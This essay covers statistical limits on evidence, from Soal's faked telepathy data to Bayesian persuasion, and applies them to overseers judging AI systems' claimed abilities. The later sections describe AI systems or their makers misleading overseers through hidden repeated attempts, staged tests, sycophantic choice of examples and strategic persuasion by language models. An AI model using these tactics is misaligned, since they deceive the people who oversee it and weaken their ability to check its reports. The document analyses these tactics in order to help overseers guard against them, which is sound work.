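Markwick's 1978 study dealt with Shackleton. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes detailed evidence about Mrs Stewart's data that came later. Its author, Donald West, began examining the surviving Stewart records with Markwick in 2000. Most of the score sheets and nearly all of the guess sheets were copies that Soal had made in the 1950s, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. Bateman said his signature on one copy was forged. On the sheets that Markwick judged to be originals, some of the target digits that produced hits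 differed from their neighbours in ink or alignment. West concludes that none of the Stewart experiments can be trusted, although it is now impossible to know whether any of the scores were genuine.

Turing (1950) had also accepted telepathy, in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence. He wrote, "Unfortunately the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming," and suggested that the game might need a "telepathy-proof room." He did not say whose experiments he meant. The remark is odd because his wartime paper had warned about theories not yet suggested.

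The statistician Andrew Gelman disputed Turing's sentence in *I disagree with Alan Turing and Daniel Kahneman regarding the strength of statistical evidence* (2014). He compared it to a similar one from 2011, in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told readers that they had "no choice" but to accept the main findings on social priming, the supposed effect of subtle cues on behaviour. Other researchers later failed to replicate a long series of priming studies. Gelman answered both men that readers do have a choice, because researchers can easily find statistically significant patterns even when they aren't fishing for them, and such patterns are often misleading when any real effect is tiny.

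Gelman was right that disbelief remained an option, but noise and flexible analysis can't explain a score like Mrs Stewart's, because a researcher would have to search through something like 2^450 analyses to find 450 bits by luck. Jaynes's explanation fits this case better. The calculation against chance was sound, but chance was the wrong alternative hypothesis to test.

### When a perfect score lowers confidence

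Jaynes assumed that deception and telepathy predicted the same results. If deception predicts the results better than the claim does, more successes can lower the claim's probability.

Suppose that a real forecaster is right 90% of the time, that a faked set-up is always right, and that the chance of faking if the claim is false is 0.001. After n correct calls in a row, the likelihood ratio is

0.9^n / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5^n)

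| Correct calls in a row | Likelihood ratio if luck is the only rival | Likelihood ratio if faking is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 18 |
| 12 | 1,157 | 227 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 121 |
| 30 | 46 million | 42 |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 5 |

For the first few calls, luck is the main alternative explanation, and each hit supports the claim. By the twelfth, a lucky guesser is less likely than a faker, and the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim peaks at about 227 to 1. From then on, each hit is a little more probable from a fake than from a real forecaster, who should miss now and then. The ratio falls to about 5 to 1 after 50 hits, and after 66 the perfect run counts against the claim. An overseer who initially gave the claim a one-in-a-million chance would raise that to about one in 4,400 at the peak. After 50 calls she would be back down to five in a million and practically certain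 that someone had faked the results.

An overseer should not treat one miss as proof of honesty, since a cautious faker would include a few. A miss does rule out a set-up that is always right, so with 49 hits in 50, the formula for that kind of faker gives a ratio of over 600 billion. But if the faked results look exactly like those of a nine-in-ten forecaster, the ratio levels off at 1,000.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed this effect in general in *Too good to be true* (2016). One of their examples is an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. From experiments with simulated crimes, they assumed that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that one parade in a hundred is biased, for instance because the suspect looks unlike the others, and that each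 witness in a biased parade picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three witnesses who all pick him raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, the highest it can go when all the witnesses agree. With five unanimous witnesses it is only 88%, with ten 59%, and with thirteen 52%. A fair parade would hardly ever produce thirteen identifications in a row, even of a guilty man, so the agreement mostly shows that the parade was biased. Even if only one parade in 10,000 were biased, ten unanimous witnesses would provide less evidence of guilt than three.

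In the model, bias affects every witness or none, whereas in practice the police might run the parade properly for some of them. Gunn and colleagues also note that confidence would eventually recover if the flawed procedure still distinguished the guilty from the innocent to some extent. Their account of ancient Jewish law is more speculative. A defendant went free if all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin voted to condemn him, and Gunn and colleagues argue that this rule made statistical sense because unanimity suggested a biased trial. The Talmud gives a different reason, which is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

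Their last example concerns computers. Many cryptographic systems need large prime numbers, and an attacker may supply a number that only looks prime. The Rabin-Miller test is a standard check. Each round rejects a number that isn't prime with a probability of at least 3/4, so such a number survives k rounds with a probability of at most 4^(−k). After 64 rounds that is 2^(−128), a common target for security. But a stray cosmic ray could flip one bit of the program in memory and make it accept everything. If p_f is the chance that this has happened, the chance of accepting a bad number is

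4^(−k) × (1 − p_f) + p_f

which is never less than p_f. Gunn and colleagues estimate p_f at 2.6 × 10^(−13) for a program that has been in memory for a month. That is tiny, but it is more than 2^80 times the target. After about 21 rounds, the machine is more likely to have failed than the test is to have missed a bad number, and further rounds achieve very little. They do no harm either. A real prime passes every round, just as a broken machine would have it do, so confidence levels off instead of falling.

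### Hume and the independent witnesses

Hume made an early version of the ceiling argument in his essay on miracles. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would compare the chance that the speaker was lying or mistaken with the chance that the event had happened. He would believe the report only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, shows that this rule needs a correction. Hume compared the probability of the event with the probability that the witness is wrong in any way. He should have used the probability of a false report of that particular event, which can be far smaller when many mistakes are possible. In Millican's version, no testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not unless a false report of it would be even less probable than the event. This is the same ceiling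 as before, so a one-in-a-million claim can't get past even odds unless e is below one in a million.

Richard Price, who arranged for the publication of Bayes's essay, argued against Hume in the 1760s that an event's improbability does not in itself weaken testimony for it. By Price's rule, if a witness is wrong one time in ten, any event he reports is 90% probable. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), harshly criticizes Hume but finds that Price was also wrong in general. Suppose a witness who mistakes colours one time in ten says that a ball drawn from an urn was white. If the urn held one white ball and one black, the report is 90% likely to be true. If it held one white ball and 999 black ones, the probability is only 1 in 112. Price's rule works for a lottery because a mistaken witness could report any of many wrong numbers.

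The better reply came from Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing engines, in 1838. He argued that if independent witnesses tell the truth more often than not, some number of them will always be enough to outweigh the improbability of a miracle. Earman made this precise. Let p be the probability that a witness reports the event if it happened, and q the probability that he reports it if it didn't. If N independent witnesses all report it, then

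posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)^N

It is enough for p to be greater than q, even if the witnesses aren't truthful more often than not. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, seven witnesses raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 83%. If p is still 0.9 but q is 0.6, each witness would report the event more often than not even if it hadn't happened, but 35 witnesses still raise its probability above 50%.

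The strength of the combined testimony depends on the witnesses being independent. Earman takes this to mean that, once we fix whether the event happened, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's. Suppose that, if the event did not happen, there is a one in a thousand chance that all seven witnesses agreed to say it did. The likelihood ratio for the more reliable group then drops from nearly five million to about 480, and the probability of the event drops from 83% to one in 2,100.

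Hume's examples fit this condition better than he made clear. He said he would accept that there had been eight days of darkness worldwide if authors in every language and travellers from every country agreed that it happened. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had risen from the dead, even if her doctors, her court and all of parliament said so. Earman questions whether Hume could maintain that refusal if he accepted Babbage's result. One good reason to treat the cases differently is that a single plot could include a court and a parliament, but hardly all the world's authors.

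### How to raise the ceiling

Babbage's argument implies that an overseer can raise the ceiling by using channels that fail independently. Each channel is a separate way for her to learn how well the system did, with its own people and equipment. If she keeps one record of the forecasts and another organisation keeps a second, and each would independently mislead her one time in a thousand, both would mislead her one time in a million. The second record therefore raises the ceiling from 1,000 to a million, and a third such record would raise it to a billion.

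The calculation changes if the two records share a weakness. For instance, both might take the events' outcomes from the same data feed, which the system's maker could alter. In every row of the next table, each record alone still misleads the overseer one time in a thousand.

| Chance of a failure that defeats both records | Ceiling with two records | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million claim |
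|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If only a tenth of each record's failures come from the shared feed, the second record multiplies the ceiling by about 10 instead of 1,000. Further records that use the same feed add almost nothing, because even a hundred of them could not raise the ceiling above 10,000. If half the failures are shared, the second record only doubles the ceiling, which adds one bit. An overseer who has two records and wants better evidence should usually look for what they have in common before asking for a third.

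The many safeguards in Soal's experiments shared a weakness. Witnesses and mailed copies protected the score sheets against changes after a session, but Soal had prepared the targets and could apparently change them, or the guesses, before anyone counted the hits. Each witness who signed a sheet confirmed the same corrupted numbers. Testing a second subject didn't help much because Soal ran both sets of tests.

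Gunn and colleagues calculate that if a computer stores one extra check bit and uses it to check memory ten times a second, an error goes undetected only if two bits flip within the same tenth of a second. Over a month, this lowers the chance of a false acceptance due to memory faults from about 2^(−42) to 2^(−108). The extra bit raises the cap on the evidence by 66 bits, provided that the flips are independent and nothing else is wrong with the machine.

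The other way to raise the ceiling is to test for a particular alternative and remove it. Suppose the overseer's e of one in a thousand has three parts: 0.0006 for the system seeing outcomes early, 0.0003 for someone altering the record, and 0.0001 for everything she hasn't thought of. If she makes early access impossible, e falls to 0.0004 and the ceiling rises to 2,500. If she also secures the record, the ceiling rises to 10,000. Securing the record alone would have raised it only to about 1,400, so removing the most probable alternative first helps more. Even after she removes both, the last 0.0001 remains, and it would limit a claim with a prior probability of one in a million to a probability of about 1%.

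Such a test works best when the alternative explanation predicts that the successes will stop. In the 1950s Soal reported spectacular telepathy between two teenage cousins in Wales, who had already been caught signalling with coughs and a creaking chair. Scott showed that a person could signal secretly with a whistle too high-pitched for adults to hear. When the boys appeared on BBC television in 1959, equipment for detecting such sounds picked up no signals, and the boys scored no better than chance. This is roughly what one would expect if they had been using a whistle, although they knew about the equipment and had supposedly lost their ability by then.

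To reduce the part of e that she can't name, the overseer needs the experiment repeated by people who share as little as possible with the original team. Soal resisted this, and the few such tests of his adult subjects did not support his findings. Denys Parsons's one brief test of Shackleton had no clear outcome, and Shackleton showed no sign of telepathy in new tests that Soal's former collaborator K. M. Goldney organised in 1960. Mrs Stewart scored at chance for the American researcher Gaither Pratt, by which time she too had reportedly lost her powers.

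## When results are picked from many attempts

One explanation Jaynes considered for Mrs Stewart's scores was that the experimenters had left out her bad days. In that case, every hit they reported could have been genuine, but the total would still have been misleading. An AI system, or the company that built it, can mislead an overseer in the same way without making a false statement, by attempting a task many times and showing only the best result.

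Suppose the system that claims to be right nine times in ten shows the overseer a batch of ten predictions, all of them correct. If this was its only batch, a forecaster with the claimed accuracy would get all ten right with a probability of 0.9^10, or 35%, and one guessing with 50% accuracy would do so with a probability of 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The likelihood ratio is about 357, or 8.5 bits of evidence for the claim.

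Now suppose the system made 1,000 batches and showed her the best one. A real forecaster is practically certain to have a perfect batch among them. A guesser has one with a probability of

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 = 0.62

so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, which is less than one bit.

The overseer usually doesn't know which of these things happened. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that the system picked its batch from 1,000, whether or not its claim is true. She then has to average over both possibilities:

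(0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.00098 + 0.1 × 0.62) ≈ 6.5

| Chance that the batch is the best of 1,000 | Likelihood ratio of ten correct calls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 357 |
| 0.1% | 218 |
| 1% | 49 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 |

If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the results were picked, she loses 5.8 of the 8.5 bits. If she were certain of it, she would lose only another two. Most of the loss therefore comes from her uncertainty about the number of attempts. Her suspicion works like e, the chance of error or deception, because it gives a guesser a 6% chance of producing a perfect batch, however unlikely that would be by luck alone.

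A longer batch provides more evidence, but selection can still weaken it. If the overseer is sure that a system made only one batch of 50 calls, a score of 45 raises the probability of a claim from one in a million to 99%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the batch was the best of 1,000, the probability rises to only 47%.

### When picked results are better than random ones

An overseer who knows the number of attempts can correct for it. If there were k attempts, the chance that at least one produced a perfect batch by luck is at most k times the chance for a single attempt. Picking a perfect batch from 1,000 attempts therefore weakens the evidence by at most a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. That could remove nearly all the evidence from ten calls, but would leave most of the evidence from 50.

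Picking can help the overseer if she knows about it. If the system is right nine times in ten, the best of 1,000 batches of 50 calls will be perfect 99.4% of the time. If it is guessing, its best batch will typically have about 36 correct calls, and the chance of a perfect one is about one in a trillion. A perfect best batch therefore carries 40 bits of evidence, whereas a single unpicked batch carries about 27 bits on average when the claim is true. Seeing all 1,000 batches would be better still.

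Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, work out when one picked result is more informative than one random result. In the simplest version of their model, each attempt produces a score equal to the system's true quality plus some random noise. An evaluator sees one score and must decide, for example, whether to approve the system. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise in a single score is at most x. The noise in the best of k scores is at most x only if the noise in all k of them is, which has a probability of F(x)^k. The condition depends on the shape of the function

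ln(−ln F(x))

The evaluator does better as k increases if the function's graph is concave (bends downwards) and worse if it is convex (bends upwards). This holds for any decision in which higher quality favours a higher action, provided that she knows k.

The graph is a straight line only for Gumbel noise, where F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Raising this F to the power k gives F(x − ln k), so the best of k scores has the same spread as a single score but is higher by ln k. An evaluator who knows k can subtract ln k and learn as much from the best score as she would from a single unselected one.

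Normally distributed noise, which follows a bell curve, has a thinner upper tail than Gumbel noise. Very high scores are so rare that the best of many attempts is quite predictable. If a single score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation is 0.59 for the best of ten and 0.35 for the best of 1,000. Picking raises the score by an amount the evaluator can subtract, and it removes some of the noise. As the number of attempts grows without limit, the evaluator can determine the system's quality exactly from a single picked score.

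With exponential noise, by contrast, picking the best score harms the evaluator. This noise can only raise a score above the true quality, and small amounts are the most common. A single score again has a standard deviation of 1 point, but the best of ten has one of 1.24. Suppose that a good system has a quality of 5 and a bad one a quality of 3. A score of 4 proves that the system is bad, while a score above 5 favours the good system by a factor of about 7, however high it is. Picking the best score therefore tends to hide the low scores, which are the only ones that can be conclusive.

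These results assume that higher quality shifts the whole range of possible scores. Ten-call batches don't satisfy that assumption, because a forecaster and a guesser can both score ten. An overseer who expects to see picked results should therefore ask for a task so hard that even the luckiest of many bad attempts would fall well short of a good one.

Some examiners deliberately let candidates pick. In the *agrégation*, a French examination for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. Whether examiners learn more about a candidate this way than from a single random subject depends on the distribution of performances, but they at least know that the candidate had two subjects to choose from.

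An earlier draft of Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection*, from 2018, considers an evaluator who doesn't know the number of attempts. With Gumbel noise, this uncertainty always harms her. The best of 1,000 scores is on average 6.9 points higher than a single score, and she can't tell whether a high score came from a better system or from more attempts. The harm can be small if the uncertainty is small. With normal noise and an equal chance of one or two attempts, she often still does better than with a random score.

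The draft finds cases in which an evaluator does better with a selected result than with a random one, even though she doesn't know it was selected. This can happen with normally distributed noise if she was strongly inclined to reject, because she already demands a score so high that bad systems rarely reach it, even with a second try. Such a high bar can protect an overseer with a very low prior, but only if the number of hidden attempts is modest compared with the odds she demands.

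### A laboratory test

Selection neglect is the mistake of treating picked results as if they were random. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, looked for it in an experiment based on a model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017). They also cite a case from outside the laboratory, in which the sponsor of Opower, an energy-saving programme, chose the first ten trial sites. The results from those sites significantly overstated the programme's average effect at the next 101.

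In the experiment, a project consisted of two bins, each equally likely to hold 50 red balls or 50 blue balls. A red ball was worth one point and a blue ball nothing, so the project was worth 0, 50 or 100 points. A "researcher", who was paid only if the project went ahead, chose one bin to open. An "evaluator" saw its colour and decided whether to give up 10, 40 or 70 points in exchange for the project.

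In the first half of the experiment, the researcher chose which bin to open without knowing the colour of either. In the second half, he first learned the colour of one bin, so his best strategy was to open that bin if it was red and the other if it was blue. This strategy raises the chance that the evaluator sees red from 1/2 to 3/4. It also lowers the project's expected value from 75 points to 67 when the evaluator sees red, and from 25 points to zero when the evaluator sees blue, because a blue bin now means that both are blue.

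The researchers followed this strategy 84% of the time. At a price of 70 points, evaluators should have accepted the project after seeing red in the first half and rejected it in the second. They accepted it 51% of the time in the first half and 46% in the second. When another group of evaluators played against computers that always followed the best strategy, their acceptance rate fell from 65% to 46%.

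The 46% figure doesn't measure how many evaluators were fooled, because many had also turned down the project when it was worth taking, and accepting it against the computers lost them only about 3 points on average. Their choices after seeing blue at a price of 10 points are a clearer test, because the project was then certain to be worthless against the computers. Evaluators still accepted it 37% of the time, compared with 88% in the first half, when accepting was right. So most of them allowed for the picking, but a substantial minority did not.

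Each group had only 18 evaluators, and the blind rounds always came first, so practice may explain some of the change. The experiment's abstract reports that the researchers always gained from being able to pick results. The evaluators gained when they were inclined to accept or roughly neutral, and lost when they were inclined to reject. An overseer who faces an extraordinary claim also starts out inclined to reject it.

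### Why silence isn't always bad news

In theory, a sceptical overseer can sometimes get a company to reveal its hidden results without forcing it to. Economists call this unravelling, and Di Tillio and colleagues trace the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose each company knows its system's test score, which was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A company can hide its score but can't fake it. The overseer judges a silent company by the average score of all the companies that would stay silent.

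1. If every company stayed silent, that average would be 5, so companies with a score of 6 or more would do better to publish.
2. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. Companies with a 3, 4 or 5 would now publish too.
3. Silence would now mean 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1. The companies with a 2 would publish, and then those with a 1.

Only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing, so the overseer can treat silence as a zero.

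The argument fails if the overseer doesn't know whether a company has anything to reveal. Suppose half the companies never ran the test, and their systems would also have averaged 5. These companies have no score to publish, so they keep the average for silent companies from falling below about 4.1. Companies that scored between 0 and 4 can then stay silent, because the overseer can't distinguish them from companies that never ran the test.

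The overseer of the forecasting system has the same problem. If she knew it had made 1,000 batches, she could insist on seeing them all and count every missing one as a failure. But she doesn't know whether there was a second batch, and an honest company can't easily prove there wasn't. If she assumes that every company is hiding failed batches, she will dismiss a real forecaster that succeeded on its only attempt.

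Even if the overseer could get every result, she might not want to read them all. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when attempts are cheap for the company and the noise has a thin enough upper tail, she can do better by committing to look at just one result. The company will then make many attempts to find a good one, and she benefits from those attempts without having to study them all. The argument depends on her working out how many attempts the company would choose to make, which requires knowing its costs and aims.

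### Examples chosen to fit the user's view

An AI assistant can also choose what to show based on what the user already believes. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses how this affects a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know that the assistant chose its examples to fit her view.

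The user starts with some evidence, d₀, which gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis in proportion to these probabilities and tells the assistant about it. An unbiased assistant would reply with an example drawn from the real world, and enough such examples would lead her to the truth, or to the closest hypothesis that she had considered. The sycophantic assistant instead draws an example, d₁, from the results that her hypothesis predicts. She updates as if it came from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have named and the examples she might have received, her new belief is

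E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average doesn't move because the examples arrive exactly as often as she expected. A large group of such users would therefore be no closer to the truth after talking to the assistant. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit the hypothesis she named, so she grows more certain of it.

Two people might ask an assistant about the forecasting system. One says she believes it is right nine times in ten, and the assistant shows her past calls of which 90% are hits. The other says he believes it is guessing, and the assistant shows him calls of which half are hits. After 50 calls each, the first has moved about 27 bits towards the claim and the second about 37 bits away from it. Neither has learned anything about the system, even though both updated correctly, without confirmation bias, on the assumption that the examples didn't depend on what they had said.

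Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people who tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers from examples such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot gave them new examples. The chatbots all used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with different instructions.

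| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random examples from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With a further chatbot, which praised the participants but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule.

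The effect on confidence is much clearer than the effect on discovery. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance. The fivefold gap between the random examples and the ordinary chatbot is too large to be easily explained by chance, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison, and people in the random group were the most likely to leave without giving a final rating. Most people in that group also failed to find the rule, though they became less sure of their wrong answers.

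### Counting attempts at open problems

AI companies have announced solutions to several open problems in mathematics, usually without saying how many problems their systems tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call these solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." An earlier project did report how many problems it tried. It ran a proof-searching system on all 353 statements of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős then available in a public library, and the system resolved nine of them.

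FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark designed to set the number of attempts in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. An AI system may try each problem only once and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

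Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five of the problems at least once across all attempts. It succeeded in all ten attempts at the two problems it had solved in the official run. It solved a third problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three. It failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems.

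If someone had published only the successes, readers would have learned, correctly, that Astra solved five significant open problems and that no successful attempt cost more than $1,400. In the full record, about 93% of the attempts failed and the total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The official run cost roughly $20,000.

The hidden failures would not have made the five proofs less reliable, because Lean checks a proof the same way whether it came from the first attempt or the thousandth. But they matter to claims about ability, such as how likely Astra is to solve the next problem of this kind. The official run suggests about 3%, though with only two successes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

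That figure applies only to this budget and this format. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, so a system could solve a problem but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof needed to show that it had solved it.

By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Because Bloom had chosen the problems before anyone solved them, outsiders can at least compare those successes with a list that OpenAI didn't pick, though they can't learn from the comparison how many attempts OpenAI made.

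### Remedies and their limits

If the company tells the overseer in advance that the next ten calls are the ones that count, ten correct calls again have a likelihood ratio of 357. The number of batches the system made in private beforehand doesn't matter, because luck in those batches doesn't carry over to new events.

An announcement only helps if somebody keeps track of all the announcements. A company could announce 1,000 trials under different names and publicise the one that went well. The same thing can happen without dishonesty. If 1,000 companies each announce one trial of a system that guesses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect batch, and the overseer is likely to hear about that one. She has to count all the systems that might have come to her attention, as well as each one's attempts.

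People also change their plans after announcing them. Batista and Griffiths registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, but later changed the statistical test for discovery rates, kept some incomplete responses they had planned to exclude, and switched the AI model that marked the answers. They disclosed and explained all three changes, and the registration let readers see what they had changed.

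Full logs let the overseer count attempts afterwards and use the evidence from the failures too. But an accurate log can still omit attempts that the company made on another machine. Bills for computing time can provide a rough check. If she can establish that nobody could have afforded more than a million batches, hidden attempts can reduce the evidence by at most 20 bits, which 24 more correct calls in an unbroken run would offset.

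The most direct remedy is for the overseer to draw fresh trials herself. She picks ten new events at random, counts every answer, and treats a refusal to answer as a miss. Then neither the number of earlier attempts nor the assistant's guess about what she wants to hear matters. She must also count every batch she draws, because drawing new batches until one convinces her is also picking results.

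Fresh trials are less useful when the achievement can happen only once. After a system has solved an open problem, the overseer would have to test it on other problems, which may be easier or harder. Fresh trials also don't protect her if the company controls the scoring or how the system receives the questions, since the company could have influenced the result before the first trial began.

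## When the AI or its maker designs the demonstration

A company can influence a result before the first trial by choosing, for example, the questions, the pass mark, or what the system can see while it works. These choices can make a pass more likely even if the company publishes every result, so this problem is different from running many trials and showing only the best one.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much someone can gain by designing the demonstration when the audience is perfectly rational. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question. He must then report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed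 the investigation.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

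The judge's probabilities are correct after every report, but the investigation hasn't helped her. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

### A limit on persuasion by design

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose an overseer starts with a probability p that a claim is true and accepts it once the probability reaches t. If she knows how the demonstration works, no design can persuade her with a probability of more than p/t. The proof is short:

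1. Averaged over all the results she might see, her probability after the demonstration equals her probability before it. This is because Σ P(result) × P(claim | result) = Σ P(claim and result) = P(claim) = p.
2. Let A be the chance of a result that raises her probability to t or more. Those results contribute at least A × t to the average, and the other results can't contribute less than zero. Therefore p ≥ A × t.
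3. Dividing by t gives A ≤ p/t.

For the judge, p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so the prosecutor's design reaches the limit. In general, a designer reaches it with a test that true claims always pass and false claims pass with probability p(1 − t)/(t(1 − p)).

A designer gains much less when the overseer demands high confidence. If she gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true and demands 95% confidence to accept it, a demonstration can have at most a 1.05-in-a-million chance of persuading her. A perfect test would persuade her one time in a million, so the designer can add only about one chance in 19 million. The prosecutor could double his convictions because the judge was willing to convict at even odds. If she could commit to convicting only at 90% confidence, his best investigation would incriminate only one innocent person in 21, and her verdicts would be right 97% of the time.

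Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer of a test can't hide or distort its result. This fits a registered clinical trial or a public taste test reasonably well. They also show that no other form of communication would give the designer a larger gain, so the limit still applies when the designer is freer to conceal things.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a designer with much of that freedom. He designs his tests in private, doesn't reveal how many he runs, and shows only the results he likes, although he can't fake any. The limit still holds if the audience understands what he might be doing, and under fairly general conditions he can still reach it. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants to be 75% sure that it is good. Suppose that after each test there is a 50% chance that the seller can run another.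 He then needs a test strict enough that a pass would make the buyer 83% sure if she knew it was the only test. Because she allows for hidden tests, a pass makes her exactly 75% sure, and she buys two times in three, as the formula predicts.

### A staged test that looks neutral

The limit depends on the overseer's understanding of the design, because the average in step 1 uses her own probabilities for each result. If those probabilities are wrong, the limit no longer applies to how often she will be persuaded.

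Suppose the maker of the forecasting system chooses the 50 test days in advance. On some of those days, a notice published the evening before settles whether the event will happen. The maker knows about the notices, but the overseer doesn't. She thinks a system without the claimed ability would have a 50% chance of being right each day, so she treats 45 correct calls out of 50 as a pass that raises the probability of the claim from one in a million to 99.7%.

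The next table shows how much evidence a pass provides. It assumes that any system can read the notices, and that on the remaining days a real forecaster is right 90% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time.

| Days settled by a notice | Chance that a guesser passes | Probability of the claim after a pass, for someone who knows the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 1 in 475 million | 99.7% |
| 10 of 50 | 1 in 1.4 million | 53% |
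| 20 of 50 | 1 in 6,200 | 0.6% |
| 30 of 50 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 40 of 50 | 62% | 1 in 620,000 |

In every row, the overseer ends up 99.7% sure. With 40 easy days, a system that can only read notices will persuade her 62% of the time, roughly 600,000 times the limit she thought she had. The maker has not hidden any calls or changed any scores. A longer test with the same share of easy days would not reveal the problem, because the guesser would still be right about 90% of the time.

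If the overseer allows for the chance that the demonstration was staged, error and deception again limit how much evidence she can get from it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar case, in which an official report is sometimes genuine and sometimes a message of the sender's choice, and the audience can't tell which.

An overseer who understands the design can't be worse off on average for seeing the result because, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains, she could always ignore it. One who mistakes a staged test for a neutral one can end up worse off. The direction of the mistake also matters when, as in the model in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), a receiver misjudges how often the sender's interests match her own. Overestimating this lets the sender mislead her more often, while underestimating it works in her favour.

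The overseer also shouldn't rely on the sender to describe the demonstration's design. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade other language models by describing their own honesty. A model selling a car might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that it would lie if the car were bad. OpenAI's GPT-5 won acceptance about 98% of the time when it combined such statements with explicit calculations, compared with 63% with a simpler approach. Some smaller models gained little or nothing.

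The method sets these percentages to make acceptance as likely as possible, but nothing obliges the seller to keep to them. A seller might admit to calling 80% of bad cars good, along with all the good ones. If that is true, the words "this car is good" have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the seller actually calls every car good, the ratio is 1, and a buyer who believes the admission will treat worthless testimony as weak evidence.

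Models can also learn to choose what to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model by rewarding it whenever it moved another model towards a chosen opinion. In their tests, the small model became about as persuasive as much larger models.

### Learning from a misaligned adviser

The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, but she faced only one question. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a person can learn from an adviser with the wrong goal when there are many questions. They represent the questions as a string of n bits, which can be thought of as a list of n products, each good (1) or bad (0). The AI knows which products are good. The human knows only the prior probabilities and the rule by which the AI chooses its messages. She scores a point for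 every product she classifies correctly, while the AI scores a point for every product she calls good, whether or not it is.

Let R₀ be the number she would expect to get right without advice. If the AI uses the rule that is best for itself, she can expect to get at most

(n + R₀) / 2

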